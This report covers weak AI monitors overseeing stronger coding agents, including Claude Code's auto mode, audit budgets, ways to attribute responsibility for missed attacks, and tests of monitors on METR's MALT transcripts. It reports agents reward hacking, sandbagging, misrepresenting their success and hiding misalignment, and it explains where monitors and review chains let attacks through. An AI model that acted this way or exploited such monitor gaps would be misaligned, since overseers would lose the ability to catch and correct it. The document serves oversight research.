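# Weak monitors of stronger AI models: evaluating the protocol and attributing a missed attack

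## What a weak monitor does and what counts as a missed attack

AI monitoring is the practice of checking what an AI system does while it works, or soon afterwards, so that someone can step in if it does harm. The need for it has grown with AI agents, models that run commands, edit files and browse the web over long tasks with little supervision. People cannot read everything these agents do, so developers use other AI models to do most of the reading. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

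In this report, the *agent* is the AI model being monitored, normally stronger than the model monitoring it. A *trusted monitor* is a model that rates how suspicious the agent's actions are. It is usually the weaker model, and its overseers judge it unlikely to work against them. The *protocol* covers what is monitored and by whom, what raises an alarm, who reads the alarm and what happens next.

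### A coding agent and its monitor

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example. A programmer describes a task, and the model edits files and runs commands on the programmer's machine until the task is done. It originally asked permission before each command or file change. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Anthropic then built "auto mode", in which a second model gives or refuses permission.

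In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also freely edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect and undo the changes later. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go first to the monitor, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model instructed to block whatever the user has not authorised. The monitor makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reviews anything it blocked more slowly. The agent receives a reason with each refusal and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in the user.

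Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that the agent could be either Sonnet 4.6 or the larger Opus 4.6 at launch. The monitor was therefore weaker than the agent in some sessions and equally strong in others.

Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no like this one. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, instructs the monitor to give a number from 0, for actions that fit the task, to 100, for actions that are probably malicious. The *threshold* is the score above which an action counts as flagged. A yes-or-no monitor also has a threshold, set by the wording of its instructions. Anthropic tells the quick pass to lean towards blocking, which amounts to setting a low threshold.

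Auto mode checks an action before it happens. Companies also monitor their own internal agents after the fact, with people more regularly involved. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how monitors read transcripts of what agents have done and flag some for human reviewers, who examine them and decide how to respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of transcripts flagged at Anthropic at roughly 100,000 a week, of which people read about 50. One or two of every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read perhaps one transcript in a million. The *audit budget* is the number of actions that people can review in a given period. Here it would be about 50 transcripts a week, if people read close to as many as they can.

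### Why the monitor is often the weaker model

The main argument for a weaker monitor is that developers can trust it more. A developer that doubts its strongest model gains little by using a second copy as the monitor, since both copies probably have the same flaws. Good test results could in principle remove the doubt, but Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at hiding misalignment (goals other than those their developers intended) and at recognising when they are being tested, so a clean result from the strongest model is weaker evidence than it used to be. A smaller or older model is presumably worse at both, which makes its clean results easier to believe. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a paper on automated code review, describes the usual research set-up as "weak trusted models" watching stronger untrusted ones.

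Calling a monitor "trusted" in this sense is a judgement about sabotage, not about how much the monitor notices. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for testing monitors, therefore treats coverage, capability and trust as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

Cost also matters, because a monitor may have to run on a large share of the agent's actions. Anthropic gives cost and accuracy as the reasons for auto mode's two passes. The quick pass is cheap enough to run on every action that reaches the monitor, and the slower, more expensive pass runs only on actions the first has flagged. Anthropic does not present Sonnet 4.6 as the more trustworthy model.

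Many monitors are themselves strong models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to watch another. A frontier monitor is more capable than a weak one, but the claim that it can be trusted is harder to defend.

A developer that chooses the weaker model gets a monitor that understands less of the agent's work. If the monitor cannot follow the agent's code, it may mistake a harmful change for ordinary engineering. Developers can recover some of this loss. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when it had more computation to spend on each case, and better still when it could read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. But *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations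 of current oversight, including readable reasoning, are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

Anthropic instead removed the agent's prose and tool outputs from what the monitor reads, so that the agent could not argue the monitor into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored both, the monitor did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. The two results come from different tasks and kinds of text, so they do not strictly conflict, but they count against a simple rule that a weak monitor improves with more to read. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* tests another remedy, in which the weak reviewer relies on checks that run independently of the agent's account and abstains where no such check exists. The defects in that study were innocent omissions, so it is unclear how well the method would work against deliberate harm.

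Weak understanding doesn't explain every miss either. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the monitor took this as consent to overwrite shared history. It is not obvious that a more capable model would read such a request more strictly.

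### Four outcomes, and the rates that come from them

Each action that reaches a monitor is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass. The table gives invented counts of each outcome for 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful.

| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | Hit (8) | False alarm (100) |
| Monitor lets it pass | Miss (2) | Correct pass (9,890) |

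The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 0.1%. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 8 in 10, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it doesn't flag, here 2 in 10. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, here 100 in 9,990, or about 1%.

These rates have different denominators. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that 100 of the 108 flags in the table are false, even though the false alarm rate is only 1%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem in real review queues. Lowering the threshold would probably catch one or both of the missed actions, but somebody would have more false alarms to read.

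The table leaves out activity that never reaches the monitor. *Coverage* is the share of the agent's activity that the monitor receives. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate, such as the project edits that auto mode lets through, and others are accidental. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found a flaw in Anthropic's internal systems that made some agent traffic much less likely to be monitored.

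An attack can also be missed after the monitor flags it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a process that starts with probes on the model's internal activity, continues through a reviewing model and two stages of automated investigation, and ends with a human response. GovAI points out that later filters can discard transcripts that a monitor flagged, and that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. Safety depends on the *end-to-end detection rate*, the share of attacks that the whole protocol catches in time to act. If every alarm has to come through one monitor, this rate cannot be higher than the monitor's hit rate and may be much lower.

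Few real attacks are known, so estimates of either rate rely on a *red team*, people or models that play the attacker to test the protocol. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety research company, tested auto mode this way by inserting made-up attacks into records of real coding work.

### When a miss is a missed attack

A *missed attack* is a deliberate harmful action by the agent that the protocol did not stop in time, whichever part let it through. "Deliberate" means only that the harm is part of what the agent is working towards.

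Much dangerous behaviour does not count as an attack. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, and use a password it found in order to finish the job. It may misjudge how far a command's effects will spread. An outsider may hijack it by planting text in a file or web page, which is known as prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own. Auto mode is meant to block the action in all four cases, but overeagerness and honest mistakes are not attacks. A hijacked agent is a borderline case because it works towards the harm, but on somebody else's instructions, so any question of blame also involves that person.

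The distinction affects how far one can rely on the evidence. The real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test set were all overeager ones, and when the company described auto mode, it was not seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice. By November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues could cite misaligned agents that had tried to hack government websites and outside companies. A monitor tuned on overeager actions may do better or worse against an agent that is trying to evade it.

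"In time" also depends on the protocol. In auto mode, it means before the command runs. Under after-the-fact monitoring, the monitor reads the transcript once the action is over, so a flag the next morning counts as a hit for the monitor but as a missed attack for the protocol if the damage happened overnight. This is one reason GovAI wants companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection.

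### The parties

Several people and organisations shape the result, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | In the Claude Code case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | The agent's training, and warnings about its known faults | Anthropic |
| The operator, who deploys the agent | The agent's tasks, access and settings | The company or person using Claude Code |
| The protocol's designer | Coverage, threshold, and the route an alarm takes | Anthropic, and the operator where it changes the rules |
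| The monitor and its developer | The verdict on each action; the training and testing behind it | Sonnet 4.6 at launch; Anthropic |
| The human reviewer | The decision on cases that reach a person | The programmer at the keyboard |

One organisation can fill several of these roles, and Anthropic fills all of them when its own staff use Claude Code. The operator and designer roles can also be hard to separate. Customers can edit which systems auto mode treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows, so a careless exception is partly the customer's design. But Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and since then some operators have been running a protocol they were notified about but never actively chose.

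*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives human reviewers the final verdict. This grants them *authority*, the right to make a decision, but not necessarily *capacity*, which is the time, access and ability to understand the decision. For example, a programmer whom the system interrupts after 20 refusals has full authority over the next command but may have little idea what it does.

### Cause, blame and accountability

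After a missed attack, people ask whose failure it was. This can mean what caused the miss, who deserves blame for it, or who must account for it and put it right, and people can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

Suppose a retailer lets Claude Code work on its online shop's live systems. An employee asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code base). The agent, pursuing some goal of its own, deletes a branch that the team still needs. The monitor correctly classes the command as a deletion, but takes the employee's request as permission and lets it through. Because the monitor didn't refuse the command, nobody gets a call. The team discovers the loss two days later, and the shop is down for an afternoon.

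A cause is anything that would have prevented the miss had it been different, and this miss had several. It would not have happened if the monitor had read the request more strictly, if a rule had sent every deletion on live systems to a person, or if the retailer had kept the agent away from those systems. The monitor's verdict is not necessarily the most important cause, even though it will stand out in the logs because it came last before the damage.

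A person who helped cause a bad outcome is to blame for it only if they could have acted otherwise and knew, or should have known, that they ought to. Anthropic has published that its monitor makes this kind of mistake about consent, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. If a manager at the retailer read that advice and ignored it to save time, the manager deserves much of the blame, despite never touching the session. The employee who typed an ordinary request deserves very little.

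Accountability is a duty to explain what happened, compensate the people harmed and repair the fault. It usually comes with a role, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The retailer owes its customers an explanation and a working shop, whoever caused the outage. The retailer can add its own block rules, but Anthropic sets the monitor's fixed instructions on how to read a user's consent, which are the same for every customer. That part of the repair therefore falls to Anthropic, even if its warnings were adequate. For outside assessments, Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that the developer name a senior employee who is formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. That person would have to answer for weaknesses that began before they took the job.

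The answers can change independently of one another. If Anthropic had known about the consent problem and kept quiet, the deletion would have the same causes and the retailer would still have to answer to its customers, but most of the blame would shift to Anthropic. Or suppose the monitor had blocked the deletion three times and the system had then sent it to the employee, who approved it in a hurry, as people in tests mostly do with dangerous commands. The last cause in the log would then be a named person's approval. The danger is that the employee becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The employee had the authority to refuse, but whether they had the capacity depends on what the screen showed them, how long they had to read it and how many similar requests they had already approved that day, which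 were mostly other people's decisions.

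## Deciding in advance who answers for which part

An organisation should look for mismatches between authority and capacity before the agent starts work. It can list every decision in its protocol that somebody has to make, name a person for each, and check that the person has both the authority and the capacity to make it. This is much harder to do fairly after an attack, because by then everyone knows which command was harmful and somebody's name is already in the log.

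Some decisions are easy to overlook because people made them before the attack. Someone chose the monitor, perhaps months earlier, and someone decided how many alarms people would read each week, and so how many would go unread.

### Decisions that nobody owns

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, study code that agents produce and people approve, where a decision can have a named approver but nobody who understands it. They say a person has authority only if the decision has a binding or irreversible effect, and capacity only if the person can work out, in the time available, what the decision rests on and how it might go wrong, well enough that it makes sense to hold them responsible. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity. One overworked reviewer therefore doesn't create a vacuum if a colleague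 with authority over the same decision understood it.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare two rates. G is the number of decisions per day that need approval, and H is the number that a person can properly check. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a change and has five hours a day for the work, so H is 30. If the agents send her 20 changes a day, she can understand them all, but if they send 300, she has one minute for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by some multiple, the reviewer has too little time to understand each decision. She then relies on substitutes for understanding, such as passing automated tests. She still signs every change, so the records look the same. Because a company can run more agents in parallel far more easily than it can find more reviewers, G can outgrow any fixed H.

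An investigator who asks after an incident why the change went through will learn that the reviewer relied on the tests, that the tests had passed, and that the test result depended on the agent's own report that it had finished. Each of these answers is correct, but nobody involved both approved the change and understood it.

The paper makes an argument about how organisations work but offers no measurements. It assumes that the critical multiple exists and holds that nobody needs to know its value. Its case study, which it calls schematic, consists of short illustrative pieces of code, with no records from a real company. For any number of reviewers, some volume of decisions would surely overwhelm them, but a company needs to know whether its own volume is that large, and the paper gives it no way to find out.

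The claim that checking collapses all at once is also doubtful. Romanchuk and Bondar say that reviewers can't preserve part of the checking beyond the critical point, but the reviewer with 300 changes could read 30 carefully and approve the other 270 without reading them properly. Only those 30 decisions would then have an owner. Pressure to keep up makes this kind of partial checking harder but not impossible.

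They also argue that more automated checks make matters worse, because reviewers look at the ticks and spend less time on the code. This may be true of tests, which add a tick to a change that a person must still approve. It applies less well to monitors, because a monitor that clears most actions by itself, as in Claude Code's auto mode, leaves people fewer decisions to make and so lowers G. However, no person looks at the actions it clears.

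Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options. A company can slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers, but this gives up much of the benefit of having them. It can let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability, although they concede that this only makes the vacuum official. Or it can make somebody responsible for whole batches of decisions.

Batch ownership seems the best fit for monitoring. At Anthropic, people read very few of the flagged transcripts, so nobody could own each unread one, but somebody can own the decision to leave them unread. That person doesn't need to understand every transcript, but does need to know what information the monitor gets, what share of attacks it misses and what decides which transcripts people read. The owner can then have the capacity to answer for the decision, provided that someone has measured these things. If nobody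 has tested the miss rate, the owner has little more basis for accepting it than a reviewer who just clicks on a green tick has for approving a change.

### Setting terms before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. Stepping in on every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while looking only at broad patterns afterwards is too late to prevent some harms. The paper therefore proposes *anticipatory oversight* as an addition to both. The person in charge, called the principal, writes down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand control back. The agent works within those terms. The principal then reads the record of what it did, revises the terms and repeats the cycle.

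Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, the decision looks reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, the agent mostly turns down students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students but had never written that down, and she discovers the omission only by reading the week's decisions together.

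Baum and colleagues sort failures by where they arise in this cycle. In a *specification failure*, the principal leaves out something her role required. The retailer in the earlier example would fail in this way if it never wrote a rule sending deletions on live systems to a person. In an *inspection failure*, nobody checks the record against the terms. The principal answers for both, except where the provider, the company that supplies the system, has made the record unreadable. The provider also answers for a *translation failure*, in which the system cannot take in the terms as written, and for a *compliance failure*, in which the agent breaks the terms and the controls do not stop it.

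Runtime monitors are among those controls, so on this account a missed attack on a system with adequate terms is normally a compliance failure that the provider must answer for. Assigning responsibility takes more care in the many real protocols where the operator has changed the monitor's rules or decided how many alarms people will read. The analysis of responsibility covers only a single principal, not cases where several people share oversight or where the principal is an institution, such as a company where one person chooses the monitor and another pays for reviews. Such a company can still use the account to sort failures, but it has to decide for itself who answers for each kind.

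The paper also holds that responsibility "is not a pie". If the retailer and Anthropic both had duties to guard against the same harm, each is fully answerable for it, and the other's responsibility does not reduce its own. *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) argues that this is because how responsible someone is depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them, and not on how responsible anybody else is. Adding a row for the audit budget to a duty table therefore doesn't reduce the reviewer's duty. The customers' financial loss does have to be divided, because it is a fixed sum.

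For Baum and colleagues, being answerable means owing an explanation, and like accountability it does not require fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that a person can answer for a harm only if they had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity with a harm they could not foresee. The reply is that taking precautions beforehand is a way of responding to those reasons, and the principal had the opportunity to do that. This seems right for people who design or pay for a protocol. It also limits what follows from a responsibility vacuum. Even if nobody understood change number 212 when it went through, whoever set up a queue that gave one reviewer 300 changes a day still owes an explanation.

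### How far one failure decided the outcome

When several parties fail together, it helps to know how much the outcome depended on each of them. Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A party's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that party's act to decide the outcome. A party that did not help cause the outcome scores 0.

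The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer both fail to stop an attack. In one layout, the reviewer reads every command independently of the monitor, and either can block a command alone. If either had blocked the attack command, the attack would have failed whatever the other did. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and each scores 1.

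In the other layout, the monitor and the reviewer both had to work. Suppose the agent has stolen a password, and stopping it requires the monitor to pause the session and the reviewer to cancel the password. If both fail, fixing only the monitor's failure would not have stopped the agent. The reviewer's failure would have to change first, so k is 1 for the monitor. The same holds for the reviewer, so each scores 1/2.

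It may seem odd that the failures score lower in the more fragile layout. The reason is that the formula measures how much turned on one failure, given that the other had also happened. For a designer, the more useful calculation is the one for a successful defence, which can be done before any attack:

| Layout | Both fail: each party's score for the attack | Both work: each party's score for stopping it |
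|---|---|---|
| Either alone is enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both must work | 1/2 | 1 |

A score of 1 in the last column means that the part's failure alone would let the attack through. Chockler and Halpern suggest this use of the score, saying that a fault-tolerant system should have no component with a high degree of responsibility for its success.

Many protocols are chains, in which the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) apply the measure to plans where one party's task can depend on another's. They want to distinguish a party that simply did not do its task from one that could not do it because of an earlier failure. Suppose the monitor misses an attack, so the reviewer never sees it. If she would have caught it, the monitor scores 1 and she scores 0. If she would have approved it anyway, both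 would have had to do better to stop the attack, so each scores 1/2.

An investigator can't tell from the log which of these is true, because the alarm never reached her. They would have to estimate it from how she handled other alarms and, in fairness, how much time she had for them. If there is little evidence, it seems better to leave the reviewer's score open than to assume she would have failed.

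### Blame and what a party could have known

Degree of responsibility is calculated as if the facts were known. People act without knowing them, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*. This is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who had it scores 1 for responsibility and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if he thought all the rifles equally likely to hold it. Reviewers who each let through part of the same pile of alarms are in a similar position. Only the one who happened to get the real attack will be named in the incident report, although she behaved no worse than her colleagues.

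In the earlier table's invented counts, 8 of the 108 flagged actions are harmful. Suppose a reviewer knows these figures and approves one flagged action without reading it. She thinks her refusal alone would stop the attack in half of the harmful cases. In the other half, a colleague would also have to act, and she expects him not to.

| What she thinks possible | Probability | Her degree of responsibility | Product |
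|---|---|---|---|
| The action is harmless | 100/108 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, and her refusal would stop it | 4/108 | 1 | 4/108 |
| Harmful, and her colleague must act too | 4/108 | 1/2 | 2/108 |

Her degree of blame is the sum of the products, 6/108, or about 0.06. If she repeats the calculation after learning that the action was an attack, only the harmful cases remain. They are equally likely, so the result is the average of 1 and 1/2, or 0.75.

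The same careless click therefore has a degree of blame of 0.06 or 0.75, depending on whose knowledge is used in the calculation, and the definition does not specify whose to use. Chockler and Halpern point out that one can also use what the person should have believed, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented danger. The higher figure is fair if the alarm showed an obvious attack and the reviewer had ten minutes to read it, because she should have known, but not if she had only four seconds. Blame therefore also depends on capacity, and an organisation that records in advance how long reviewers have for each alarm will have much less to argue about later.

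The low figure also applies only to a single approval. A manager who tells the team to approve all 108 flags unread can be practically certain that attacks will get through. The manager therefore deserves a great deal of blame for that instruction, even though a reviewer deserves little for any one approval.

### Objections to the scores

Chockler and Halpern doubt whether they have measured responsibility in the ordinary sense. Their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note a conflict with American law, under which one wrongdoer's involvement does not always reduce another's responsibility.

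The half-scores look like shares of a fixed total, a view of responsibility that Baum and colleagues reject. If both checks had to work, a reviewer who ignores her task scores 1 when the monitor worked but only 1/2 when it also failed. If a protocol has five necessary steps and all of them fail, every party scores 1/5, so the worst-run protocol produces the lowest scores. One reply is that the scores are not shares, since they add up to 2 when either check would have been enough. On this view, they describe how the failures combined, and a party that scores 1/2 may still owe a full explanation. This is a good defence of the scores, but it means that nobody should read them as a measure of guilt.

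*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) raises a harder problem. Two employees at a chemical plant must each press a button at the same moment to prevent an explosion. Both keep reading their magazines instead. Sartorio argues that each is responsible for the explosion, because otherwise two wrongs would cancel each other out. She then changes the story so that a machine is supposed to press the second button, and it jams. In this version, she thinks the remaining employee is responsible for not trying, but not for the explosion. The 1/(k+1) formula gives the employee 1/2 in both versions, because it treats a change in a machine the same as a change in a person.

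The second story closely resembles a reviewer paired with a monitor. If Sartorio is right, a negligent reviewer might escape responsibility for an attack because the monitor had failed too. But a monitor's miss is not quite like a jammed button, because somebody may have chosen that monitor knowing that it missed such attacks. A human decision would then lie behind the mechanical failure. It is unclear whether this makes the case more like the first story, but it is a good reason to record who chose the monitor and what they knew.

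The formula also deals crudely with the size of each party's contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person leaving 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another leaving 100, when the porch can bear only 999. They give each person a score of 1/2, feel that the first deserves more, and propose weights to fix this. But by their own definition each should score 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch, and weights would not change that. Weights do matter when both checks had to work to stop the attack. If the monitor has weight 3 and the reviewer weight 1, the monitor scores 3/4 and the reviewer 1/4. Weights could reflect a reviewer's limited capacity, but somebody has to choose them, and every party will want a low weight after an attack.

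Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and considers replacements. One would halve the score with each further change, so five failures in a five-step protocol would each score 1/16. Another would base the score on how many different changes would make the party's act decisive. He cites experiments suggesting that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original formula, and later ones suggesting that people also consider the number of ways an act could become decisive.

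For a protocol, the choice of formula probably matters less than what goes into the model. Halpern stresses that only things the model treats as changeable can count as causes. When a drunk teenager dies on a sharp bend, most people blame the drink, but a road engineer may look at the bend. If an investigator's model of a missed attack contains only the monitor's verdict and the reviewer's click, whoever cut the audit budget scores 0, however large the cut. Listing the decisions in advance makes it harder to leave that person out.

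### A sample duty table

The table below is for the retailer, assuming it has grown large enough to run its own monitor and review team. It uses job titles, but a real table would name people and include a date. The last column lists what each person puts in writing before the agent starts.

| Decision | Who answers | What they need | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems the agent can reach | Head of engineering | A full list of its access rights; the power to refuse | Systems in scope, and those off limits |
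| Which monitor to use | Head of security | Tests of this monitor on this agent's work | The model chosen, the alternatives, and the reasons |
| What the monitor sees | Platform lead | A map of everywhere the agent acts | Known gaps in coverage |
| The threshold for an alarm | Monitoring lead | Hit and false alarm rates at several settings | The setting and the expected number of flags |
| The audit budget | Operations director | Expected flags, and the time a proper review takes | Reviews per week, and flags left unread |
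| Accepting the expected miss rate | Chief technology officer | End-to-end test results; the power to raise the budget or withdraw the agent | The share of attacks expected to get through |
| The verdict on one alarm | Reviewer on duty | The command, its context and enough time; the right to answer "I can't tell" | The verdict, the reason and the time taken |
| What happens to unread flags | Monitoring lead | A random sample of them to read | How the sample is drawn, and what it found last time |
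| Stopping the agent | Engineer on call | A tested way to cut off access at any hour | The longest acceptable delay after an alarm |
| Faults in the supplied models | A named contact at the supplier | Reports of misses from customers | Known faults, and the date customers heard of them |
| Revising the rules | Head of security | Time to read whole sessions, as well as single alarms | The date of the next revision |

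The row for the miss rate should name the most senior person. If the operations director pays for 50 reviews a week, and tests suggest that three attacks in ten will then get through, somebody has to decide whether the retailer can accept that. The decision means little unless that person can also refuse to deploy the system. Baum and colleagues similarly conclude that there is a duty not to deploy any system that nobody can oversee properly.

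A company can also fill in every row without changing anything in practice. Baum and colleagues warn that written rules and inspection records can turn into theatre, and a named person who lacks time or information may become a moral crumple zone. One quick check is to ask each person on the list, without notice, to explain their decision and say what would change it. If the reviewer on duty has 300 alarms and cannot explain the last one she approved, the retailer has found a responsibility vacuum in time to reduce the number of alarms or hire more reviewers.

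## Measuring what the monitor can detect

The choices of monitor and threshold in the duty table depend on tests of the monitor without the people who read its alarms. Such a test needs transcripts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. The monitor scores each transcript without seeing its label, and the tester compares the scores with the labels.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose the retailer has 15 labelled transcripts, and its monitor scores them from 0 to 10. The five harmful ones score 10, 9, 7, 4 and 1. The ten harmless ones score 8, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The results depend on the threshold:

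| Flag scores above | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 20% |
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 100% | 60% |

A *ROC curve* plots a monitor's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. A perfect monitor has a threshold at which it catches every attack and raises no false alarms. A monitor that guesses has a hit rate equal to its false alarm rate at every threshold, so its curve is a diagonal line.

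The *area under the curve* reduces all this to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. The retailer's 5 harmful and 10 harmless transcripts form 50 pairs. The harmful transcripts with scores of 10 and 9 each scored higher than all ten harmless ones, the 7 scored higher than nine, the 4 higher than eight and the 1 higher than four. These add up to 41 of the 50 pairs, so the area is 0.82. Random guessing would give an area of about 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

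The area is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. But a company runs its monitor at one threshold, and the area averages over many that no company would use. For a monitor that only answers yes or no, with hit rate h and false alarm rate f, the area is (1 + h − f)/2. A monitor that flags 81% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones has an area of 0.90, and so does one that flags 99% and 19%. But in 10,000 transcripts with ten harmful ones, the first raises about 100 false alarms and the second about 1,900. If the company can only handle a 5% false alarm rate, it would have to discard about three quarters of the second monitor's flags at random, and that monitor's hit rate would fall to 26%.

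A tester should report the hit rate at a false alarm rate that the company's reviewers can handle, and include the area under the ROC curve only as supporting information.

### METR's labelled transcripts

Real labelled transcripts are hard to get. In October 2025 METR released a set called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), with 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. It focuses on two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scoring, without doing the intended work. One agent, asked to make a training script run faster, skipped the training and handed back the original model. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse than the model could, for example by making mistakes or refusing on a pretext.

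METR looked for natural cases by searching old transcripts for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from automated classification. People then reviewed every candidate and found 103 natural cases of reward hacking. METR found no clear natural sandbagging, only behaviour that might hint at it, such as 32 runs where the agent gave up with plenty of resources left. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in several ways, which added 1,505 transcripts. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model edit the mentions out.

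For comparison, reviewers confirmed 1,014 transcripts as harmless. METR presumes that another 8,229 are harmless but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. It rightly left them out of its monitoring results. If the estimate is correct, a perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled transcripts and appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6%.

Each monitor read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk as context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. GPT-5 did best overall. The highest areas under the ROC curve were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR also reports the hit rate at a 5% false alarm rate, because its staff could check roughly that share of transcripts by hand during an evaluation. The best monitors' hit rates were 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging, which METR's summary gives as 80% to 90%.

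Nobody could have worked out these hit rates from the areas. In signal detection theory, the simplest model assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts form two bell curves of equal width. The hit rate is then

h = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(A) + Φ⁻¹(f))

where A is the area, f is the false alarm rate and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With A = 0.91 and f = 0.05, the formula gives a hit rate of about 60%, well below the 78% that METR measured. For reward hacking it gives 80%, against a measured 87%.

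Real monitor scores don't follow a bell curve. METR found that monitors rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5 used them more than the others did. A monitor that gives only 0 or 10 has only one useful threshold, so its owner can't make it slightly more or less cautious by moving the threshold between 4 and 6.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference for reward hacking but reduced the detection of sandbagging. A plausible explanation is that cheating leaves traces in the agent's code, while an agent that decides to do badly may reveal this only in its reasoning. The size of the effect is less clear. METR calls access to reasoning "key" for detecting sandbagging in one place and describes a "slight dip" without it in another. Also, few of the reward hacking cases had visible reasoning to hide.

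METR acknowledges weaknesses in the data. The natural cases are few and not very varied. If the 87% comes from all 103 of them, sampling error alone gives a range of about 80% to 94%. The sandbagging cases are often obvious. In one edited transcript, the agent's reasoning still says "I want to sabotage this task". An agent that tried harder to hide its intent could evade detection more often, so the hit rates may be too high. METR concludes that a good result on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

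The search for natural cases may also make the monitors look better than they are. METR found reward hacking partly through suspicious words and scores, so the set is less likely to include agents that cheat without leaving either. When METR added transcripts with other kinds of misbehaviour, monitors looking for reward hacking raised more "false" alarms, often on sandbagging. These alarms may not matter much in practice, because most companies would want to read those transcripts anyway.

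Natural cases should now be easier to find. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, or around 170 sessions. That is more than the total number of natural reward hacking cases in MALT.

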